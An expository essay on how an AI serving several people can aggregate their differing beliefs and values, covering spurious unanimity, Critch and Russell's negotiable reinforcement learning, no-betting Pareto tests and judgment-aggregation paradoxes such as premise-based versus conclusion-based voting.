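Pivato and Tchouante think a single theorem shouldn't determine both a group's values and its beliefs, because choosing values is an ethical problem and choosing beliefs is an epistemic one. Their solution uses events that people consider nearly equally likely even when their other beliefs are very different. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will all say there is about a 10% chance that its fifth decimal digit is a 7. If the Pareto principle covers only options that depend on events like this, the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, but its beliefs can be anything.

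A separate condition in the same paper covers options with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. For people with exact probabilities, this condition makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of theirs and doesn't constrain the group's values. A developer could accept the theorem about values without this condition, and should leave the condition out when people have separate evidence, because averaging handles such evidence badly.

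### How much agreement is enough?

The results so far assume that everyone assigns an exact probability to every event. Real people are often less precise, and this sometimes makes it easier for a group to respect unanimity. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes an earlier theorem by Danan, Gajdos and colleagues about people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and state a preference only if it holds across the whole range. Such a group can respect every unanimous preference and give everyone's values some weight if at least one probability is plausible to all of them.

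Suppose Ben's range for the probability of harm is 8% to 22%, Cal's is 2% to 10%, and the group adopts 9%, which lies in both ranges. Any preference they both state must hold for each of them at 9%, so it holds for a weighted sum of their utilities too. Using ranges also removes the earlier conflict over an answer with a benefit of 2.5. Ben wants the answer because his expected harm is at most 2.2, but Cal doesn't state a preference because Cal's expected harm runs from 0.8 to 4.

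Nakamura then studies people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. They may prefer an option even if it does slightly worse under a probability they take less seriously. Overlapping ranges are no longer enough. Unless everyone finds the same probability most plausible, the group must give somebody's values no weight, even if people's views differ only slightly.

A further problem arises when members withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider a principle under which the group shouldn't judge one option at least as good as another if no member does. In their example, Ann and Bob compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one situation, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each situation.

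Ann's expected utility from the reform ranges from −50 to 10, and so does Bob's, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good. But their average utility is −20 in both situations, so a group that weights them equally prefers the status quo whatever it believes. Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, but each hesitates because of different probabilities, the ones that favour them personally. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group following this principle can give weight to several people's values only if those people share a single exact probability. They recommend applying the principle only when people rank the relevant outcomes in the same way.

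These results make exact unanimity look like a poor basis for a group agent, since people nearly always have small differences of opinion. They don't show that these differences do much practical damage. If Ben and Cal put the chance of harm at 5% and 5.1%, separate pooling will overrule their shared preference only when the benefit is very close to the expected harm.

### The case for respecting unanimity anyway

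An assistant that refuses to build the bridge leaves A and B with 0, when each expects 7 from building it. The assistant acts only for them, and neither asked it to protect the other. If they know the risks and only they will bear the consequences, their consent seems a good reason to build, as it would be for a bet between them.

Mongin partly accepts this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns decisions. In his view, citizens' unanimous decisions have authority because the citizens made them, and he doubts that conflicting reasons are enough to undermine that authority. So A and B could authorise the bridge by voting for it, but a survey showing that they both prefer it would carry less weight.

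Overruling people also raises a practical problem, because an assistant can't tell that an agreement is spurious without knowing what its principals believe and what they value, and choices alone often don't reveal this. Dietrich notes that some theorists react by becoming more cautious about unanimity, while others reject the idea of spurious unanimity and return to the full Pareto principle. He cites Yves Sprumont's work as an example of the second view. Rejecting the idea altogether seems too strong, because people can often state their probabilities. But an assistant that guesses those probabilities wrong may overrule a sound agreement.

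Consent counts for less if it depends on not knowing the other side's reasons. If A learned that B wants the bridge because B expects no crowds, A might revise the 90% estimate or decide that the agreement was fragile. One of them will also lose 11. An assistant that knows this could tell them both before building anything, then ask again. If they still want the bridge, the assistant has their informed permission, but their agreement is still not evidence that the bridge will do more good than harm.

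### Training on unanimous approval

RLHF gives the assistant no chance to ask people for their reasons, and it strongly rewards responses they all prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 100% chance that one response is preferred to another corresponds to an infinite gap between their scores, so a reward model fitting unanimous labels keeps widening the gap until another part of training stops it. Spurious agreement is therefore rewarded as strongly as agreement for shared reasons.

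Suppose annotators who support two rival parties all approve of a chatbot that urges undecided people to vote, because each side expects those people to vote for its party. Their labels are unanimous, like A and B's preference for the bridge. Once the annotators learn which party the advice helps, the other party's supporters will want the chatbot to stop, but the reward model will keep rewarding the advice until developers collect new labels.

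The same can happen with the drug answer whose benefit is 2.5. If a study puts the chance of harm at 20%, Ben still wants the answer, but Cal's expected harm rises from 2 to 8, so he wants a refusal.

The theorems guarantee that such cases exist but don't show how often they arise among annotators. A larger and more varied group offers some protection. If beliefs and values vary independently, it will probably include someone like Dora, who shares Ben's probability and Cal's weight and would break their agreement. Liu and Ditto also found that people expect more harm from acts they consider immoral, which suggests that people who are only mildly concerned about a harm seldom think it likely. The risk is greater when people expect what they hope for, as both duellists do.

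Developers who want to catch these cases need to ask about beliefs when annotators agree as well as when they disagree. They could repeat a sample of unanimous comparisons with the relevant probability stated in the prompt. If some annotators then switch, their approval depended on their beliefs about that probability, and developers can train the assistant to give the approved answer only when the facts support it.

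## Should a shared AI settle bets between the people it serves?

An AI with one set of beliefs and one set of values must sometimes override a preference that all its principals share. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that an AI that keeps the Pareto principle instead has no single set of beliefs. It judges what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the values of whoever predicted better, which in effect settles bets between its principals.

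### The cake example

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

An even split of the cake is worth 20 to Alice and 20 to Bob. The robot could instead give the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers the bet. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Always splitting the cake is therefore not Pareto-optimal.

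A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and they split it if r is between those values. At exactly 2/3 two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Bob would never get more than half, so his expected utility would be at most 20. The same limit applies to Alice when r is 1/3.

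The robot can carry out the bet if each person's weight can change. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to red, which yields 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1.

| What the robot does | Value at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Value after a red cake (0.9 and 0.1) |
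|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice the whole cake | 15 | 27 |
| Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Gives Bob the whole cake | 15 | 3 |

A milder disagreement wouldn't lead to a bet. If Alice thought red was 60% likely and Bob 40%, a red cake would move the weights only to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split it. Both would prefer the split, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

### The theorem and why it holds

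Critch and Russell give each principal a utility function and a world model. The world model contains the principal's probabilities for how the world starts out, how the AI's actions change it, and what the AI will observe. For two principals, the theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights for which the AI, at every step i, chooses an action a that maximises

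w₁ × P₁(o≤i | do(a<i)) × E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, a] + w₂ × P₂(o≤i | do(a<i)) × E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, a]

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.
- o≤i is everything the AI has observed up to now, and a<i is everything it has done before now. Together they make up the history hᵢ.
- Pⱼ(o≤i | do(a<i)) is the probability that principal j's world model gave in advance to those observations, if the AI took those actions.
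- Uⱼ is principal j's utility function, which covers the whole course of events.
- Eⱼ[Uⱼ | hᵢ, a] is the utility principal j's model predicts, given the history, if the AI now does a and then follows its policy.

The AI may also choose at random between actions. The same result holds for more than two principals.

The proof starts from the fact that the AI can choose between whole policies at random. The pairs of expected utilities it can achieve therefore form a convex region, and any Pareto-optimal point in such a region maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

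Suppose someone secretly tossed a coin before the AI started. With probability w₁ the coin landed on Alice's side, so the world works as Alice believes and only Alice's utility counts. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and only Bob's utility counts. Maximising expected utility in this set-up is the same as maximising the weighted sum. The AI never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin landed on Alice's side, so when the AI sees one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of that side from 0.5 to 0.9. The shifting weights are the AI's changing probabilities for the coin.

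If the principals have the same beliefs, they agree on how likely each observation is. Their weights then never change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum of utilities.

The coin example also shows why the result is strange. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, points out that the result ties a question about how the world works to a question about whose utility ought to count. This link comes entirely from requiring Pareto optimality and doesn't correspond to anything in the world. The same requirement would make the AI build A and B's bridge, since both of them want it.

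The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Serving only Alice is usually Pareto-optimal too, so the principals still have to bargain over how much each counts at the start.

### A losing principal on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell named this approach negotiable reinforcement learning and tested it in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Their agent moved around a small, icy simulated grid, and its two principals wanted it to reach different kinds of goal. Principal 1 believed every move would work, while Principal 2 believed the ice would make 20% of moves go wrong.

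In a run where every move worked, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal, then turned towards Principal 1's after eight successful moves. Eight successes in a row are about six times as likely under Principal 1's model as under Principal 2's (1 / 0.8⁸). In a second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and could never recover, because later updates could only multiply it.

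Desai and colleagues also estimated how the loser would see their own prospects as a run progressed. At each point, they ran 100 simulations of a world that worked as the loser believed. In the first run, Principal 2's prospects looked good until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. Someone in this position may want to end the cooperation.

Letting the loser back out would undermine the bet from the start. If Bob can insist on half the cake after it turns out to be red, and Alice can do the same after it turns out to be green, each of them gets 20 whatever the colour. The policy is worth 27 only if neither can back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy depends on the principals still being willing to honour the deal once they know who won. One of their main examples is two nations sharing a powerful AI, where it would be hard to hold the loser to the agreement.

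### Losing a say over values

Giving better forecasters more say about facts is reasonable, but under the theorem they also get more say about values, which can have perverse results.

Suppose Ben and Cal share the drug assistant with equal starting weights, and each is certain of his own figure for the chance of harm. The assistant observes 20 people who follow the advice, and four of them get hurt. That result is about 16 times as likely at Ben's 20% as at Cal's 5%, so Ben's weight rises to 94%. A user then asks about a second drug, for which both men put the chance of harm at 5%. With a benefit of 1, answering is worth 0.5 to Ben and −1 to Cal. The assistant would have refused at equal weights, because the average is −0.25, but it now answers because the weighted average is 0.94 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.41.

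The assistant has learned that the first drug is more dangerous than Cal thought, and it responds by worrying less about harm from the second. But the 20 cases are no evidence about how much harm matters. (If the two were less certain, they would revise their own figures as well, and the weights would usually move less.)

Small errors also add up. Suppose an event happens on 60% of days, and Alice correctly puts its chance at 60% each day while Bob puts it at 50%. After 100 typical days, Bob's weight has dropped from 50% to about 12%. After a year it is below 0.1%. This can happen even if the event has nothing to do with their real disagreements, provided the AI observes it. People with less education or worse access to information would tend to lose influence this way, even over decisions about their own interests.

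### Bets that cannot be good for everyone

Alice and Bob's utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under an even split, whatever the colour. Their shared preference for the bet is spurious unanimity, as in the duel, because they can't both be right about the odds.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for such cases. They compare two trades. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because one puts the chance at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The two trades are mathematically the same, but an observer has no reason to talk anyone out of the fruit trade, since tastes can't be mistaken. In the oil trade, there is no single probability at which both people would expect to gain.

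Under their no-betting condition, one option counts as better for the group than another only if

1. everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs, and
2. there is some single set of probabilities at which everyone affected would still prefer it if they all held those beliefs.

The cake bet fails the second part. Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The bridge fails too, because A needs the chance of crowds to be above 55% and B needs it to be below 45%.

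The condition allows people with different beliefs to trade. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur thinks a start-up has a 90% chance of success, while an investor puts it at 30%. The investor provides $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal is good for the investor if the chance of success is above about 18%, and good for the entrepreneur, who no longer risks any money, at any chance above zero. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would also gain from it if they shared any estimate above about 18%.

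The test uses people's utilities and needs no information about their actual beliefs. This would help a developer who doesn't trust what people say they believe, although their utilities can be just as hard to find out.

This test is also rather lenient. When the drug answer has a benefit of 2.5, Ben and Cal both want it, and they would both still want it if they agreed on Cal's 5%, so their agreement passes. But if Ben's 20% is right, the answer is bad by Cal's values. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter test that would reject this agreement. It requires each person to think the deal is good for everybody involved, so that nobody knowingly profits from what they regard as another person's mistake. However, somebody again has to know what people believe.

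Neither test determines how the robot should divide the cake. Both remove an argument for the bet, which leaves more policies that no other policy beats, including giving everything to Alice. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original test may also rule out too much when people don't reason with exact probabilities.

### Would people report their beliefs honestly?

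One NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought the weighting rule would discourage cheating, because a principal gains weight by supplying an accurate model. Critch is less confident and lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

The cake example supports Critch. Suppose Alice tells the robot that red and green are equally likely, while Bob reports his real belief. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.83, still enough to get her all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight rises only to 0.64, so they share it. Alice still privately thinks red is 90% likely, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 18 by his own beliefs. The table shows what each expects, with Alice's figure first.

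| | Bob is honest | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice says 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each of them does better by saying 50%, whatever the other does. If both say 50%, the robot splits the cake and the gain from betting disappears. Alice gets less weight by lying when the cake is red, but an honest report would have given her more weight than she needed. In other problems, people would have other reasons to lie or to be honest, so a developer can't rely on the rule to keep them truthful.

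### Why the principals must know each other's beliefs

Lying isn't possible in the theorem's own setting, because Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they choose the policy. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Without it, Alice might learn something from Bob's willingness to bet on green and no longer want the bet. Under the assumption, Alice and Bob have already taken each other's opinions into account and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, people who update by Bayes' rule can do this only if their priors differ.

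In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that different priors are realistic, since people differ in genes, culture and education. But Critch doubted that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement. They may be using words differently, for example, and in Critch's experience a longer conversation always uncovers some confusion or missing information.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disagreement is irrational, but it also counts against applying the theorem. If most disagreements involve information that people haven't shared, an AI that settles bets will often reward people for knowing things the others were never told. In Critch's example, a guest agrees to record a podcast with software that the host knows is bad for privacy. Both want to go ahead, but the guest ends up worse off because they didn't know about the privacy problem.

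### Fairness against cooperation

Critch doesn't recommend the policy the theorem describes, and told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things." The argument for the policy is that it helps people reach an agreement. Each party compares the shared AI with its best alternative, such as building its own AI. A party is more likely to walk away if the shared policy could have made it better off without making the other worse off. Companies or countries might then race to build rival systems, leaving less time to make them safe. Critch sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness to people who hold false beliefs, and has no formula for balancing the two.

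Another NIPS reviewer questioned whether people would accept the policy, since they often prefer a fair deal to an unfair one that is Pareto-optimal. If Alice and Bob do too, offering them an even split might be a better way to get them to share the robot.

Filan suggested that the stock market already rewards people who know more, and that most people accept this. Critch replied that the market concentrates resources among those who predict well, and pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests. Unlike an investor, who loses the money invested in a wrong guess, a principal who guesses wrong loses influence over everything the AI does afterwards.

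Critch would most like to add a way for principals to share information. An AI should leave people's preferences roughly as they are, but it can help them improve their beliefs. The 2017 paper suggests that Bob might even trade what he knows for a larger say. At the time of the interview, scattered researchers had shown interest in the result, but it had not led to a surge of follow-up work.

A shared AI probably shouldn't settle bets unless its principals ask it to. As with the bridge, it could first tell each of them what the other believes. If they still want to bet, it could let them stake a particular cake while keeping their weights fixed for every other decision. They would lose some of the gains described in the theorem, since both would gladly bet more, but neither would lose their say over unrelated decisions by being wrong about the colour of a cake.

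## Should a group vote on the reasons or on the conclusion?

The methods described so far need people's probabilities and utilities as numbers. A group can also use yes/no votes to separate beliefs from values. Under a premise-based procedure, the principals vote on each reason for a decision, then derive the decision from the results. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they weigh the reasons privately and vote only on the decision. These procedures can lead to opposite decisions even when everyone votes honestly and reasons correctly.

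### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

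| | The contract forbade the action | The defendant did it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the three majority findings, taken together, contradict the law. A court that votes on the premises would find the defendant liable, but a court that votes on the conclusion would not. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma in 2001, because it can arise in any group that tries to decide on the basis of reasons.

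Ana, Ben and Cal have the same problem. Say that harm is likely if its chance is above 10%, and that it weighs heavily if its weight is above 20. In their example, the chance is 5% or 20%, the weight is 10 or 40, and the benefit is 1, so the assistant should refuse if harm is likely, weighs heavily, or both.

| | Harm is likely | Harm weighs heavily | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | No |
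| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The group rejects each reason for refusing by two votes to one, but also votes two to one to refuse. The only difference from the court is that either reason alone is enough here, whereas the judges needed both.

Using the numbers themselves doesn't remove the conflict. The median weight is 10 and the median probability is 5%, so the expected harm is 0.5 and the assistant answers. The mean weight is 20 and the mean probability is 10%, so the expected harm is 2 and the assistant refuses. With either method, the result also changes if the group combines the three members' expected harms instead of combining weights and probabilities separately. The median of the expected harms is 2 instead of 0.5, and their mean is 1.5 instead of 2.

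In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Multiplying the median estimates of the first two gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averages also conflict, since multiplying them gives €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion.

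How often this happens depends on the mix of opinions. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates the chance of a conflict when voters form their opinions independently. If all four combinations of yes and no on two reasons are equally common, the chance is 9% in a group of three and about 25% in a large group. If 33% of the population is like Ana, 33% like Ben, 33% like Cal and 1% like Dora, who accepts both reasons, the chance is 22% in a group of three, 62% in a group of 11 and 99.9% in a group of 101. But if 51% are like Ana, the chance of a conflict falls towards zero as the group grows, because most people then want an answer.

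The published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), suggests that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. But these calculations assume certain mixes of opinion, so they don't show how often real groups face it.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. As Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, describe the theorem, no rule for combining yes/no judgments on suitably connected claims meets four conditions:

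- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of opinions, as long as each member answers every question and doesn't contradict themselves.
- Collective rationality: the group also answers every question without contradicting itself.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which member holds which opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

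The drug example proves this for a group of three. Only Ben accepts that harm is likely, only Cal accepts that it weighs heavily, and only Ana accepts that the assistant should answer. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that claims with equal support get equal treatment. Each claim has one supporter, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it has two reasons to refuse but concludes that the assistant should answer. If it rejects them, it has no reason to refuse but concludes that the assistant should refuse.

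Dietrich and List also prove a version that lets the group treat different claims differently. The group's judgment on each claim must still depend only on members' judgments on that claim, and the group must accept any claim that everyone accepts. If the claims are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship meets these conditions. This result implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

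The three claims about the drug are not that closely connected if the group has fixed the rule linking them in advance. The group could accept each claim whenever at least one member does. This never produces a contradiction, because at least one member wants to refuse exactly when at least one member accepts one of the reasons. But any single member can force a refusal, which might suit a request for weapon designs better than an ordinary medical question.

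Dietrich and List (2026) extend the problem to numerical estimates. Their theorem applies whenever one quantity is a function of two or more others, as when expected harm depends on probability and weight. One of its conditions is that the group's estimates shouldn't change when a member switches to agreeing with them. Averaging violates this condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if a member who said 10 switches to 15.

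### Ways out

A group could drop the demand that the rule work for all combinations of opinions. Majority voting is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on each claim, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Ana, Ben and Cal can't line up this way. Each would have to stand at an end, because Ben and Cal are each alone in accepting one of the reasons, and Ana is alone in wanting an answer.

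For numerical estimates, Dietrich and List show that medians are consistent if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. This condition would hold if people who thought harm more likely also always gave it more weight. Liu and Ditto found that people expect more harm from acts they consider immoral, which suggests such a tendency, but a developer can't assume the condition will hold.

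The other ways out keep all the opinions and give up a different condition.

| Procedure | How it works | Result for Ana, Ben and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Vote on the reasons and derive the decision | Answer |
| Conclusion-based | Vote only on the decision | Refuse, with no group view on the reasons |
| Sequential | Vote in a fixed order, letting earlier results settle later questions where they can | Depends on the order |
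| Distance-based | Choose the consistent set of judgments with the fewest differences from the members' | A three-way tie |

Suppose the three use a sequential procedure and vote first to refuse, then that harm isn't likely. They have to accept that harm weighs heavily, although two of them deny it. If their second vote had been on the weight instead, they would have had to accept that harm is likely. If they vote on both reasons before the conclusion, the result is the same as under the premise-based procedure.

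Distance-based procedures come from computer science, where researchers use them to merge conflicting databases. If the group adopts Ana's judgments, it differs from Ben on two claims and from Cal on two, for a total of four. Ben's and Cal's judgments also give totals of four, and Dora's give five. Two of the three tied results are refusals, but the group still needs a way to break the tie.

Most of the debate is about the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, which differ in accuracy, in how well they resist dishonest voting, and in whether they respect unanimous agreement.

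### Which procedure is more accurate?

In *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their article *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), Bovens and Rabinowicz compare voting on the reasons with voting on the conclusion for questions that have correct answers. In their example, a university department must decide whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold for each requirement, and that a voter who is right about one is no more likely to be right about the other.

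If the aim is to reach the right decision for the right reasons, premise-based voting is always at least as good as voting on the conclusion. If the same majority is right about both teaching and research, then a majority is right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities may consist of different people.

If only the decision matters, voting on the conclusion can be better, because a voter with mistaken reasons can still reach the right conclusion. Suppose tenure requires both good teaching and good research, and a candidate teaches well but does poor research. A voter who is wrong about both still votes correctly against tenure. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this helps most when there are few voters, each voter is not very reliable, and few candidates deserve tenure.

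The results also apply when either of two reasons is enough, with yes and no swapped. Suppose an assistant should refuse if a drug is dangerous or if the user is a child. The table shows the results of Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas for this rule, assuming that each reason holds in half of cases, independently of the other.

| Voters | Each voter's chance of being right about each reason | Premise-based decision is right | Conclusion-based decision is right |
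|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| 101 | 80% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The large group of 60% voters does badly under the conclusion-based procedure because it almost always refuses wrongly when neither reason to refuse holds. In those cases, a voter favors answering only if they are right about both reasons, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. About 64% of voters therefore see at least one reason to refuse, and in a large group they are almost always the majority.

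According to List, when neither reason holds, a voter is right about the decision more than half the time only if their chance of being right about each reason is above √0.5, or about 71%. Between 50% and 71%, a growing group becomes certain to get these cases wrong under conclusion-based voting but right under premise-based voting. Above 71%, both procedures approach certainty of being right as the group grows. When at least one reason holds, both do so at any level above 50%, and conclusion-based voting approaches it faster.

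A small panel of weak judges may do slightly better by voting on the conclusion, while a large group of moderately good judges should vote on the reasons. The difference shrinks if judges who are right about one reason tend to be right about the other. If every judge is right about both or wrong about both, both procedures always give the same result.

Real voters also share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Dietrich and List's 2026 study allows for this and for numerical answers. It calls people competent on a quantity in a given situation if each person has less than a 50% chance of overestimating it and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. If people tend to be competent but aren't always, the median answer becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy never approaches certainty.

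Dietrich and List suggest a premise-based version where the group takes the median for each basic quantity and calculates the rest from those medians. This keeps the median's accuracy on the basic quantities and avoids contradictions. According to LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), the findings also matter for systems where several AI agents combine information. A developer who asks a panel of models whether to refuse a request could therefore have them vote on each reason.

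### Voting dishonestly on the reasons

All these comparisons assume that people vote honestly. Under the premise-based procedure, the assistant answers if Ana, Ben and Cal are honest. But Cal can make it refuse by voting that harm is likely, even though he doesn't believe it, because the claim then passes by two votes to one. Ben could get the same result by voting that harm weighs heavily. The conclusion-based procedure doesn't allow this, since nobody can get the decision they want by voting against it.

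In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List show that voters' motives matter to this choice. Reason-oriented people want the group's judgment on each reason to match their own, and they have no incentive to lie under premise-based voting. Outcome-oriented people care only about the decision. If everyone is outcome-oriented, premise-based and conclusion-based voting lead to the same decision in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own vote.

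The drug case shows why. Ben and Cal want the assistant to refuse, so they vote yes on both reasons to give a refusal the best chance. Ana wants it to answer, so she votes no on both. The assistant refuses, as it would if they had voted on the decision. But the group has now also declared that harm is likely and that it weighs heavily, although two of its three members disbelieve each claim.

Members can use the same tactic with numerical estimates. Suppose the group averages its members' probabilities and weights, and the benefit of answering is 1.75. If everyone reports honestly, the expected harm is 2, so the assistant refuses. If Ana reports a 0% chance of harm instead of 5%, the expected harm falls to 1.67 and the assistant answers.

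Medians are harder to manipulate, because nobody can pull the median probability towards their own belief by exaggerating. But Cal can still report a 20% chance of harm to raise the median to 20%. Multiplying this by the median weight of 10 gives an expected harm of 2, which leads to a refusal. To get the decision he wants, Cal has moved the group's probability further from what he believes.

No clever design removes this completely. For questions connected like these, Dietrich and List's 2026 study proves that every rule gives somebody an opportunity to manipulate in some situation, if the rule

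- works for all consistent opinions,
- gives consistent results,
- treats members equally, and
- doesn't favour one set of estimates over another when the group is split between the two.

Cal has an opportunity to sway the decision by lying, but he has an incentive to do so only if he can guess fairly well how the others will vote and cares more about the decision than about telling the truth. Paid annotators who never see each other's answers probably have little reason to lie, while two rival companies negotiating over a shared AI have plenty of reason to.

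Conclusion-based voting, however, hides people's reasoning, so a voter can ignore the agreed reasons or add private ones. Bovens and Rabinowicz raise this problem as an open question. A manager who dislikes medical questions because they bring complaints could vote to refuse without mentioning complaints. Under premise-based voting, that manager would at least have to make a false statement about the drug to support refusal.

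### When the reasons override everyone

With two reasons and an odd number of voters, a majority vote on the reasons can't override a unanimous group. If either reason alone is enough for a refusal and everyone favors refusal, each person accepts at least one reason, so at least one reason must win a majority. This guarantee doesn't hold with three reasons.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives the example of a court that must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the damage by that negligence. Each of the three judges rejects a different one of these claims. All three would deny damages, but every claim passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on each claim separately awards them.

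The court could avoid this by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each claim. When any one of three reasons is enough for a decision, the group could instead accept any reason that at least a third of its members accept.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't work for more complex rules. Suppose an assistant should refuse if at least two of four warning signs are present. Three people all see the first sign, and each also sees a different one of the other three. They all want a refusal, but only the first sign wins a majority, so the assistant answers. If one vote were enough to establish a sign, the assistant would refuse when three people each saw only one sign, and each saw a different one, even though all three would want an answer.

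Nehring proves that this conflict is unavoidable for a large class of decisions. Suppose a decision depends on at least five reasons, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself, and accepting another reason never counts against the decision. Any procedure that settles each reason separately will then sometimes override a unanimous group, unless one person dictates the result. Many decisions an assistant makes are plausibly like this, since it has to weigh several considerations and none is decisive alone.

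A group can respect unanimity if it stops deciding each reason separately. Under Nehring's example, the maxmin rule, the group scores each consistent set of judgments by the support for its least popular judgment, then adopts the set with the highest score. But this rule can have strange side effects. In a case with seven judges, the court's finding on negligence flips when two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though no judge changes their mind about negligence.

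### Whose interests are at stake?

According to Nehring, whether a group's members should mind having their shared conclusion overridden depends on whose interests the decision affects. Suppose two people would share the profits of an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One person gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%, so each puts the chance of success at 9% and wants to decline. But if they pool their views on each event separately, both events get 50%, the chance of success is 25%, and the group invests.

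This is a case of shared self-interest, and Nehring thinks the two should decline. The money is theirs, and each still expects a loss after hearing the other's opinion. Telling them that the group knows better would be paternalistic.

Now suppose they share responsibility as trustees investing money for a child. Their own preferences don't count in themselves, and their opinions matter only as evidence. Nehring argues that if the evidence about the two events is separate, their opinions on each event already contain everything relevant, so their agreement about the investment adds no information. The trustees may therefore be right to invest, even though either of them acting alone should decline. Nehring admits that this is somewhat paradoxical.

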